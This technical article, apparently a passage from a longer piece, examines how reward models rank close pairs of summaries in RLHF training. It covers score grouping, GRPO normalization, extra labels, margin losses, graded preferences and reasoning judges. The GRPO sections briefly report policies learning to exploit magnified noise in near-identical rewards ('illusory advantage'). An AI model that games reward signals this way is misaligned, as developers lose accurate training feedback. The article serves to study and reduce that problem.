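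They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models, at two strengths of the KL penalty, and tested it on instructions and two sets of mathematics problems. Grouped scores gave better results in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. The threshold for a difference was lenient, at one standard deviation across three runs, but it could still hide failures. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the harder mathematics set fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent because one run learned to answer the wrong questions, yet the runs varied so much that this drop counted as no change.

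Some of the benefit of grouping scores came from reducing the accuracy lost in training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, accuracy on the same problems fell from 47.2 percent before any training to 39.5 percent after training on raw scores and 45.9 percent after training on grouped scores.

### Where the spread comes from

Dividing the variance into parts makes the disagreement between the two papers easier to see. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is worse, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The total variance is 0.14, of which 0.08 comes from the gap between C and the average of the other two, and 0.06 from the gap between A and B. All of this variance speeds up training by the measure Razin and colleagues use, but Viswanathan and colleagues' argument implies that the 0.06, over two-fifths of the total, trains the policy to write A instead of B for no gain.

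The experiments with narrowed scores can't settle this, because they used ArmoRM as the standard for true quality, and ArmoRM was the least specific of the four reward models on the ties prompts. Whenever it scored two equally good answers differently, the difference counted as real, and a policy that learned it appeared to improve. The two accounts are still mostly compatible. Low variance slows learning whatever its source, and a combination of variance and accuracy predicted improvement better than variance alone.

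### Whether exact ties exist

Specificity is meaningful only if some answers are exactly equal in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that some are, because people can perceive only a limited number of differences. They also point out that if quality varied continuously, exact ties would have zero probability, and accuracy would be the same as discriminative ability.

Red and green are clearly tied as colors of the rainbow, but ties between summaries are less clear-cut. Equal scores are reasonable when a vote is even, but if the vote reflects opposed tastes, the two summaries aren't interchangeable for a given reader. Treating summaries as tied whenever people can't tell them apart also doesn't sort them into neat levels. In a series like Luce's cups of coffee, where nobody can tell neighbors apart, any grouping that separates the first cup from the last must also separate two neighbors.

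If small differences are real, grouping discards useful information. When a reward model perfectly ranks 16 summaries of normally distributed quality, the best is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores only show which summaries are in the top four, a random choice from that group averages 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, and if they only show the top eight, the average falls to 0.76. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that identical rewards give a policy gradient no signal about which output was preferable. This would happen whenever all the outputs fall into one group, most often with a well-trained policy, whose summaries are close together.

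Small real improvements can add up over many rounds of training, and so can a small bonus for length. Grouping weakens both effects, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that it may slow learning and lower a policy's peak ability. Grouping makes the most sense when developers have reason to think small score differences are mostly error.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

Some training methods enlarge small differences instead of grouping close scores together. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the first example, the scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would become the same numbers.

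In the example, which has no noise, this division seems to solve the problem of low variance, and the accurate narrow scores improve quality about 1.4 times as fast as the less accurate wide ones. In practice, the division doesn't seem to remove the effect completely. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* notes that low variance also slowed training in the GRPO experiments by Razin and colleagues.

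Suppose every score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the quality of a post's summaries has a standard deviation of 1, error accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in their scores. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.1, error accounts for 80 percent. Without division by the standard deviation of the scores, the error has the same effect on updates for both posts. With the division, both posts get updates of the same overall size, but the updates for the close summaries are mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for the noise in GRPO's estimate of the gradient. For a fixed amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum squared error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation of the scores quadruples that minimum.

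*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests training without the division. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scores from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, and GPT-4o judged quality. Leaving out the division raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 57.0 to 61.2 percent, and from 48.7 to 52.6 percent after adjusting for length. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. The policy's answers also became slightly more varied. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program scores each answer 0 or 1. This is consistent with enlarged errors causing the harm, although mathematics and creative writing differ in many other ways.

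The same problem occurs with images. A reward model gives nearly identical scores to a group of generated images, the division magnifies the differences, and the policy learns to exploit them. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage."

With rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the spread can't enlarge differences much. In a group of eight, the scaling factor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups that contain both values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows, for a recommendation system, that rewards based on the share of people who chose an answer are riskier. If only one of 40 people named an item, and one output in the group includes it, that single vote can count as much as if all 40 had named it. One model's training broke down under such rewards. But a smaller model trained well on them with its output length also controlled, and dividing by the spread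 helped it, so the 40-fold enlargement is a worst case.

Not all related methods divide by the spread. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. This matters for the evidence on grouped scores because Viswanathan and colleagues used GRPO in all their training runs. Grouping turns many tiny differences into exact ties, which the division can't enlarge, but if it separates two equally good outputs by mistake, they get a full-sized difference. Some of the improvement they found may therefore come from protecting the policy against GRPO's scaling, and developers who train without the division might gain less from grouping.

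## How accuracy on close pairs can be raised

To rank close summaries more accurately, developers have to improve the reward model itself, most directly by training a larger model on more labels. Grouping or rescaling the scores changes how a policy responds to the reward model, but it can't identify the better of two close summaries if the reward model can't.

### More labels and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

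If those trends held, raising accuracy by ten points with more data alone would take about nine doublings, or some 500 times as many labels. OpenAI would have needed about 35 million comparisons instead of 65,000. Doing it with a larger model alone would take between five and six doublings, from 6.7 billion parameters to over 300 billion. If the two gains add up, a reward model eleven times as large, trained on eleven times as many labels, would also gain ten points. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 were already more than twenty times OpenAI's number.

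The trends describe validation pairs of every kind, so the effect on close pairs could differ. OpenAI's two reward models provide a rough check. The larger one has five times as many parameters, which the trend predicts should add 4.3 points. It scored 4.9 points higher on samples from the trained policy. That difference has a standard error of up to 3 points, but it gives no sign that size helps less on close pairs. The gain from size looks smaller on Chatbot Arena votes. In tests by Frick and colleagues, Athene-RM-70B's agreement with the votes was only 2 points higher than Athene-RM-8B's, or about 0.6 points per doubling of parameters.

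Neither trend can continue forever, because disagreement among labelers limits measured accuracy on the trained policy's pairs to somewhere between 60 and 73 percent. A ten-point gain from 62.3 percent would nearly reach the top of that range.

### Several labels for each pair

Developers can also pay for better labels instead of more pairs. When at least three of OpenAI's labelers judged the same comparison, using the majority's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If the labelers made independent mistakes and the researchers made none, the majority would have reached 81 percent. But the researchers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time on samples from a supervised model, and allowing for that inconsistency lowers the prediction to about 78 percent. The observed gain is therefore close to what independent mistakes would produce.

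The gain could be larger on the closest pairs. Labelers agreed on 60.4 percent of pairs from the trained policy. If all those pairs split them in the same proportion, each labeler picked the more popular summary 72.8 percent of the time. A majority of three picks it when all three labelers do, or exactly two:

0.728³ + 3 × 0.728² × 0.272 = 0.818

The majority of three labels is right 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for a single label, but the same three labels could have gone to three different pairs. If one bit settles which summary most people prefer, a single label supplies 0.16 bits and the majority label supplies 0.32. The majority label therefore provides about as much information as two single labels but requires three. Keeping the full count, so that a 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote, raises the total to 0.38 bits, which is still less than the 0.47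 bits from labeling three separate pairs once each.

Tripling the number of pairs should add about 1.7 points of accuracy by the 2020 trend, and doubling it about 1.1. New pairs also bring new posts and new kinds of mistakes. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could collect more comparisons, and this calculation supports that choice. Repeated labels help even less if disagreement is concentrated in some pairs. For example, if labelers all agree on a fifth of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, extra votes don't make the labels more accurate in either group.

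When a dataset has several labels per pair, it makes sense to use all of them, because the majority's choice alone makes a 6–5 pair look the same as an 11–0 pair. Using the share of votes for each response instead trains the model to give the responses in a 6–5 pair nearly equal scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared Bradley–Terry models trained in these two ways in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The models trained on vote shares matched more Chatbot Arena votes when the training data came from MultiPref (59.3 percent instead of 57.1) or HelpSteer3 (60.9 instead of 60.3), and slightly fewer with a third dataset (59.2 instead of 59.5).

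Extra labels are more clearly worthwhile in a test set, where they reduce noise in the reference answers. They also raise measured accuracy. If every pair split labelers 73–27, a reward model that matches one labeler on 62.3 percent of pairs would match the majority of three labelers on about 67 percent without having improved.

### Discussion and training

OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on pairs they had discussed, which could reflect either better judgment or conformity. A developer could test which by having two groups discuss the same pairs separately. The two groups should agree with each other more often than two individuals do if discussion brings out facts that individuals miss, but not if it mainly produces conformity.

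Training labelers is a cheaper way to correct common mistakes. OpenAI's new labelers first judged a shared set of pairs, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On samples from the smaller supervised model, labelers later agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time (± 2), at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent, ± 4). More training to match the researchers would therefore have helped little unless the researchers first agreed with one another more often.

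### Which pairs to label

If labels are expensive, developers should favor close pairs when collecting them, because under the Bradley–Terry model those labels give the most information about the gap between the two summaries' scores. The information per label is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a labeler prefers the first summary, and it is largest when p is 0.5. This quantity, the Fisher information, is the curvature of the average loss at its minimum. The greater the curvature, the more precisely the labels determine the gap.

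| True score gap | Votes for the better summary | Fisher information, p(1 − p) | Labels needed to measure the gap to ± 0.5 | Information about which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 | 0.72 bits |

When one summary is clearly better than the other, a label is strong evidence of which is better but reveals very little about how much better, because nearly everyone would choose the same summary whether the gap was 3 or 4. A reward model has to learn how much each quality matters, such as how much a missing fact should lower the score compared with an error. For that purpose, one label on an evenly matched pair is more informative than five on a pair with a gap of 3.

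This advantage depends on close pairs being no noisier than others. In Thurstone's account, a vote can be close because labelers' impressions vary widely, as they may for the wedding-dress summaries. A comparison with s times the usual noise gives 1/s² as much information. Noise 2.4 times the usual amount would cancel the advantage over a pair with a gap of 3.

A reward model also can't learn everything from close pairs. Suppose labelers split evenly whenever one summary has an extra fact and the other has one fewer error. Their votes show that adding a fact matters as much as removing an error, but not that either change improves a summary. A reward model that ignored facts and errors would predict the same split, and so would one that rewarded errors and penalized facts. Only clearer pairs can show that labelers prefer summaries with more facts and fewer errors.

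An experiment by Gooding and Mansoor fits this reasoning. From the OpenAI comparisons that had more than one label, they drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, a mixed set that reproduced the range of agreement in the full data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 random pairs. The model trained on the mixed set improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy, while the one trained on the low-agreement set did clearly worst. The random sample had nearly the same make-up as the mixed set and gave similar results.

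The mix of training pairs affects which qualities of a summary a reward model learns to measure, as well as how accurate it is. When the reward models' scores were compared with experts' ratings of news summaries, the rank correlation for relevance, meaning how well a summary selects the important content, was 0.74 after training on the mixed set, 0.51 after the high-agreement set and 0.09 after the low-agreement set. For factual consistency, the high-agreement set did best, at 0.75, and the mixed set reached only 0.35.

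The low-agreement set was an extreme case because Gooding and Mansoor favored pairs with many votes and an even split. For a pair like the road-trip summaries, with 11 votes each, any single "correct" answer is arbitrary. Pairs with a small but real majority could be more useful, and OpenAI's experience suggests that they are. For each labeler, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the confidence level above which that person's labels would match the researchers' 80 percent of the time. Labels below this level improved the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

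*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed pairs with similar responses before training its reward model. For some prompts, annotators also edited the response they had chosen to improve it, which gave the model a three-way ranking of edited, chosen and rejected responses. Edits may be the better way to teach small differences. OpenAI's labelers preferred edited summaries to the originals about 86 percent of the time, so an edited pair can be close in wording and still have a reliable label.

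Pairs that are close for the model but not for people should be especially valuable, since they combine high Fisher information with a trustworthy label. Chen and colleagues selected training pairs in roughly this way for RightDiff, a reward model that writes out its reasoning. They had an early version judge each pair eight times and kept those it got right between two and six times. They had already discarded pairs on which a much larger language model disagreed with the original label, which should have removed many pairs with doubtful labels.

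Accuracy also depends on where the training pairs come from. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models were 66.0 percent accurate on the policy's outputs when trained on that policy's own outputs, and 58.7 percent accurate when trained on other models' outputs. At the rate accuracy rose with data in OpenAI's results, a gain of that size would otherwise take nearly seven doublings of the data.

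### Using the strength of a preference

Developers who ask people how strongly they prefer their choice can use the answer in training. Meta did this for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

Here σ is the logistic function. In the stronger of two versions, m was 3 when an annotator called the chosen answer "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". If the chosen answer leads by one point and the annotator called it significantly better, the ordinary loss is 0.31. The margin raises the loss to 2.13, the same as if the chosen answer were two points behind without a margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

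The Llama 2 team compared both versions with the ordinary loss on its helpfulness test set. In the weaker version, the margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

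The large margin added 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and nothing on the closest ones, where m is zero and so the loss is unchanged. It also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which the team warned could affect reinforcement learning.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), Qin, Feng and Yang found gains of a similar size when GPT-4 supplied the margins for pairs of chatbot answers. Accuracy rose from 60.8 to 61.7 percent on the ordinary test set and from 64.3 to 65.6 percent on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. By OpenAI's trend, doubling the data would have raised accuracy about as much. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

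The margins in these losses are numbers that someone picked by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, had the reward model learn them instead. They divided the line of possible score gaps into segments, one for each grade from much worse to much better, with a segment around zero for "about equal". The model learns the scores and the boundaries together, and the probability of a grade is

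P(grade) = σ(upper boundary − gap) − σ(lower boundary − gap)

If "slightly better" covers score gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, its probability is 24 percent when the gap is 1 and 2 percent when the gap is 5. Training on that label therefore moves the gap toward 1, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however weak the preference. Training on graded labels should suit close pairs because it penalizes large gaps between their scores.

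The evidence so far is mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The best version of their method beat all three earlier ways of using graded preferences, including the margin loss, in 7 of the 12 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench, against 80.2 for the margin loss. With Mistral-7B, however, it scored 77.9, against 80.0 for the best earlier method. Both benchmarks consist mainly of pairs with a definite winner, so they don't measure how much the method helps on close pairs.

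The mistakes became less serious as well as less frequent. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, while the new model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. A policy would learn less from such narrow mistakes. But training penalized large boundaries, which tends to keep all the scores small, so part of the drop in the average size of the mistakes may only be a change of scale.

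In another test, the researchers shifted the labels by one grade to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 81 and 85 percent even when they shifted every label. This suggests that annotators who use the scale inconsistently may not lower accuracy much, and that the difference between neighboring grades, such as "slightly better" and "better", contributed little to accuracy.

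### Predicting how much opinions vary

Instead of a single score, Fang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, an average quality r and a spread s. Following Thurstone, the chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty is that doubling every r and every s leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the two numbers.

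One solution was to add rough labels that sort single responses into categories such as bad, normal and good. Suppose the boundaries between categories are at −1 and 1. If a summary has an 84 percent chance of exceeding −1 and a 16 percent chance of exceeding 1, then its score r is 0 and its spread s is 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 percent, r is still 0 but s is 2. The labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge.

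With rough labels from one such judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 83.8 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.4 percent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When trained on MultiPref, the two models scored 80.4 and 71.7 percent. But agreement with Chatbot Arena votes barely differed. It was 61.4 percent with the labels and 60.9 percent for the Bradley–Terry model after training on HelpSteer3, and 58.2 and 59.3 percent after training on MultiPref. The method seems to help mostly on clear pairs. Some of the gain must come from the outside judge's labels, which the Bradley–Terry models did not receive. Without those labels, predicting a spread made little difference to accuracy.

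The spread may be more useful when the reward model is used to select outputs or train a policy. In best-of-n, Fang and colleagues got better results by lowering the score of responses with a large predicted spread, so that a response people were likely to disagree about needed a higher average to be selected. Their reward model also stayed reliable during PPO, while the version without the rough labels soon led to worse outputs. A separate reward model scored the outputs in both tests, so neither result shows that people would prefer them.

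### Judges that reason before choosing

A generative reward model writes an analysis before it names the better response, so it can check each claim against the post. Chen and colleagues built one called RightDiff. It first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both responses on each criterion, and picks a winner. The criteria are therefore specific to the pair, unlike rubrics written for a prompt in advance.

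| Reward model | RewardBench, ordinary chat | RewardBench, hard chat | RM-Bench, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff (8B) | 89.4% | 82.6% | 73.1% |
| RubricARM (8B), also generative | 90.8% | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 96.1% | 76.1% | 67.2% |
| ArmoRM (8B), single score | 96.9% | 76.8% | 67.8% |
| InternLM2 (7B), single score | 99.2% | 69.5% | 61.7% |

RightDiff was about 5 points better than ArmoRM on both sets of subtle pairs and 7.5 points worse on ordinary chat. Writing an analysis isn't enough by itself to produce this gain on subtle pairs. The other seven generative reward models in the comparison scored between 60.5 and 81.1 percent on hard chat, and the lowest of them did worse than all the single-score models.

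The choice of what to reward in training seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.5 percent before reinforcement learning to 71.8 percent. In 21.6 percent of cases, the model reached the right verdict without identifying the differences that supported it. Their full method rewards a correct verdict only to the extent that the differences the model lists match a set of reference reasons. With this reward, accuracy rose to 76.1 percent, and unsupported correct verdicts fell to 5.1 percent.

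RightDiff also matched 77.7 percent of human preferences in a test built from HelpSteer3, compared with 68.2 percent for a model that was only instructed to follow the same format. But Chen and colleagues excluded pairs on which the annotators disagreed. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) reports that four earlier reasoning judges of about 7 billion parameters were 60.5 to 69.3 percent accurate on a different HelpSteer3 test, close to the range of OpenAI's reward models in 2020.

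Style differences are still hard for every kind of reward model. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 of them on responses that were equally correct and differed only in style. The best reached 70.0 percent accuracy on pairs, and generative reward models did especially badly on writing tasks. Single-score models had the best balance of accuracy and consistency. Summarization may have the same problem, because two samples from a good policy often contain the same facts and differ mainly in phrasing and emphasis.

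Reasoning also takes more compute. RightDiff's analyses could run to 4,096 tokens during training, while a single-score model reads each summary once and writes nothing. Because RightDiff compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time, finding the best of 16 summaries takes at least 15 comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 120. Repeating the judgment improves accuracy but multiplies the compute. In *Judging in Latent Space*, a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.5 percent across eight benchmarks with one judgment per pair and 67.0 percent with the majority of five. The paper's own method, which replaces the written analysis with a compressed internal one, averaged 67.8 percent with five votes.

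RightDiff's tests covered chat, mathematics, programming and safety, so its value for summaries is uncertain. It would probably help most where labelers and reward models overlook something in the post. A judge that lists differences might notice that one flea-treatment summary says that no treatment has worked, although the writer's dogs get relief from Comfortis. The wedding-dress pair is harder because the judge could correctly find that one summary invents a doubt and the other leaves out the bridal party, and still have to guess which fault the next labeler minds more.
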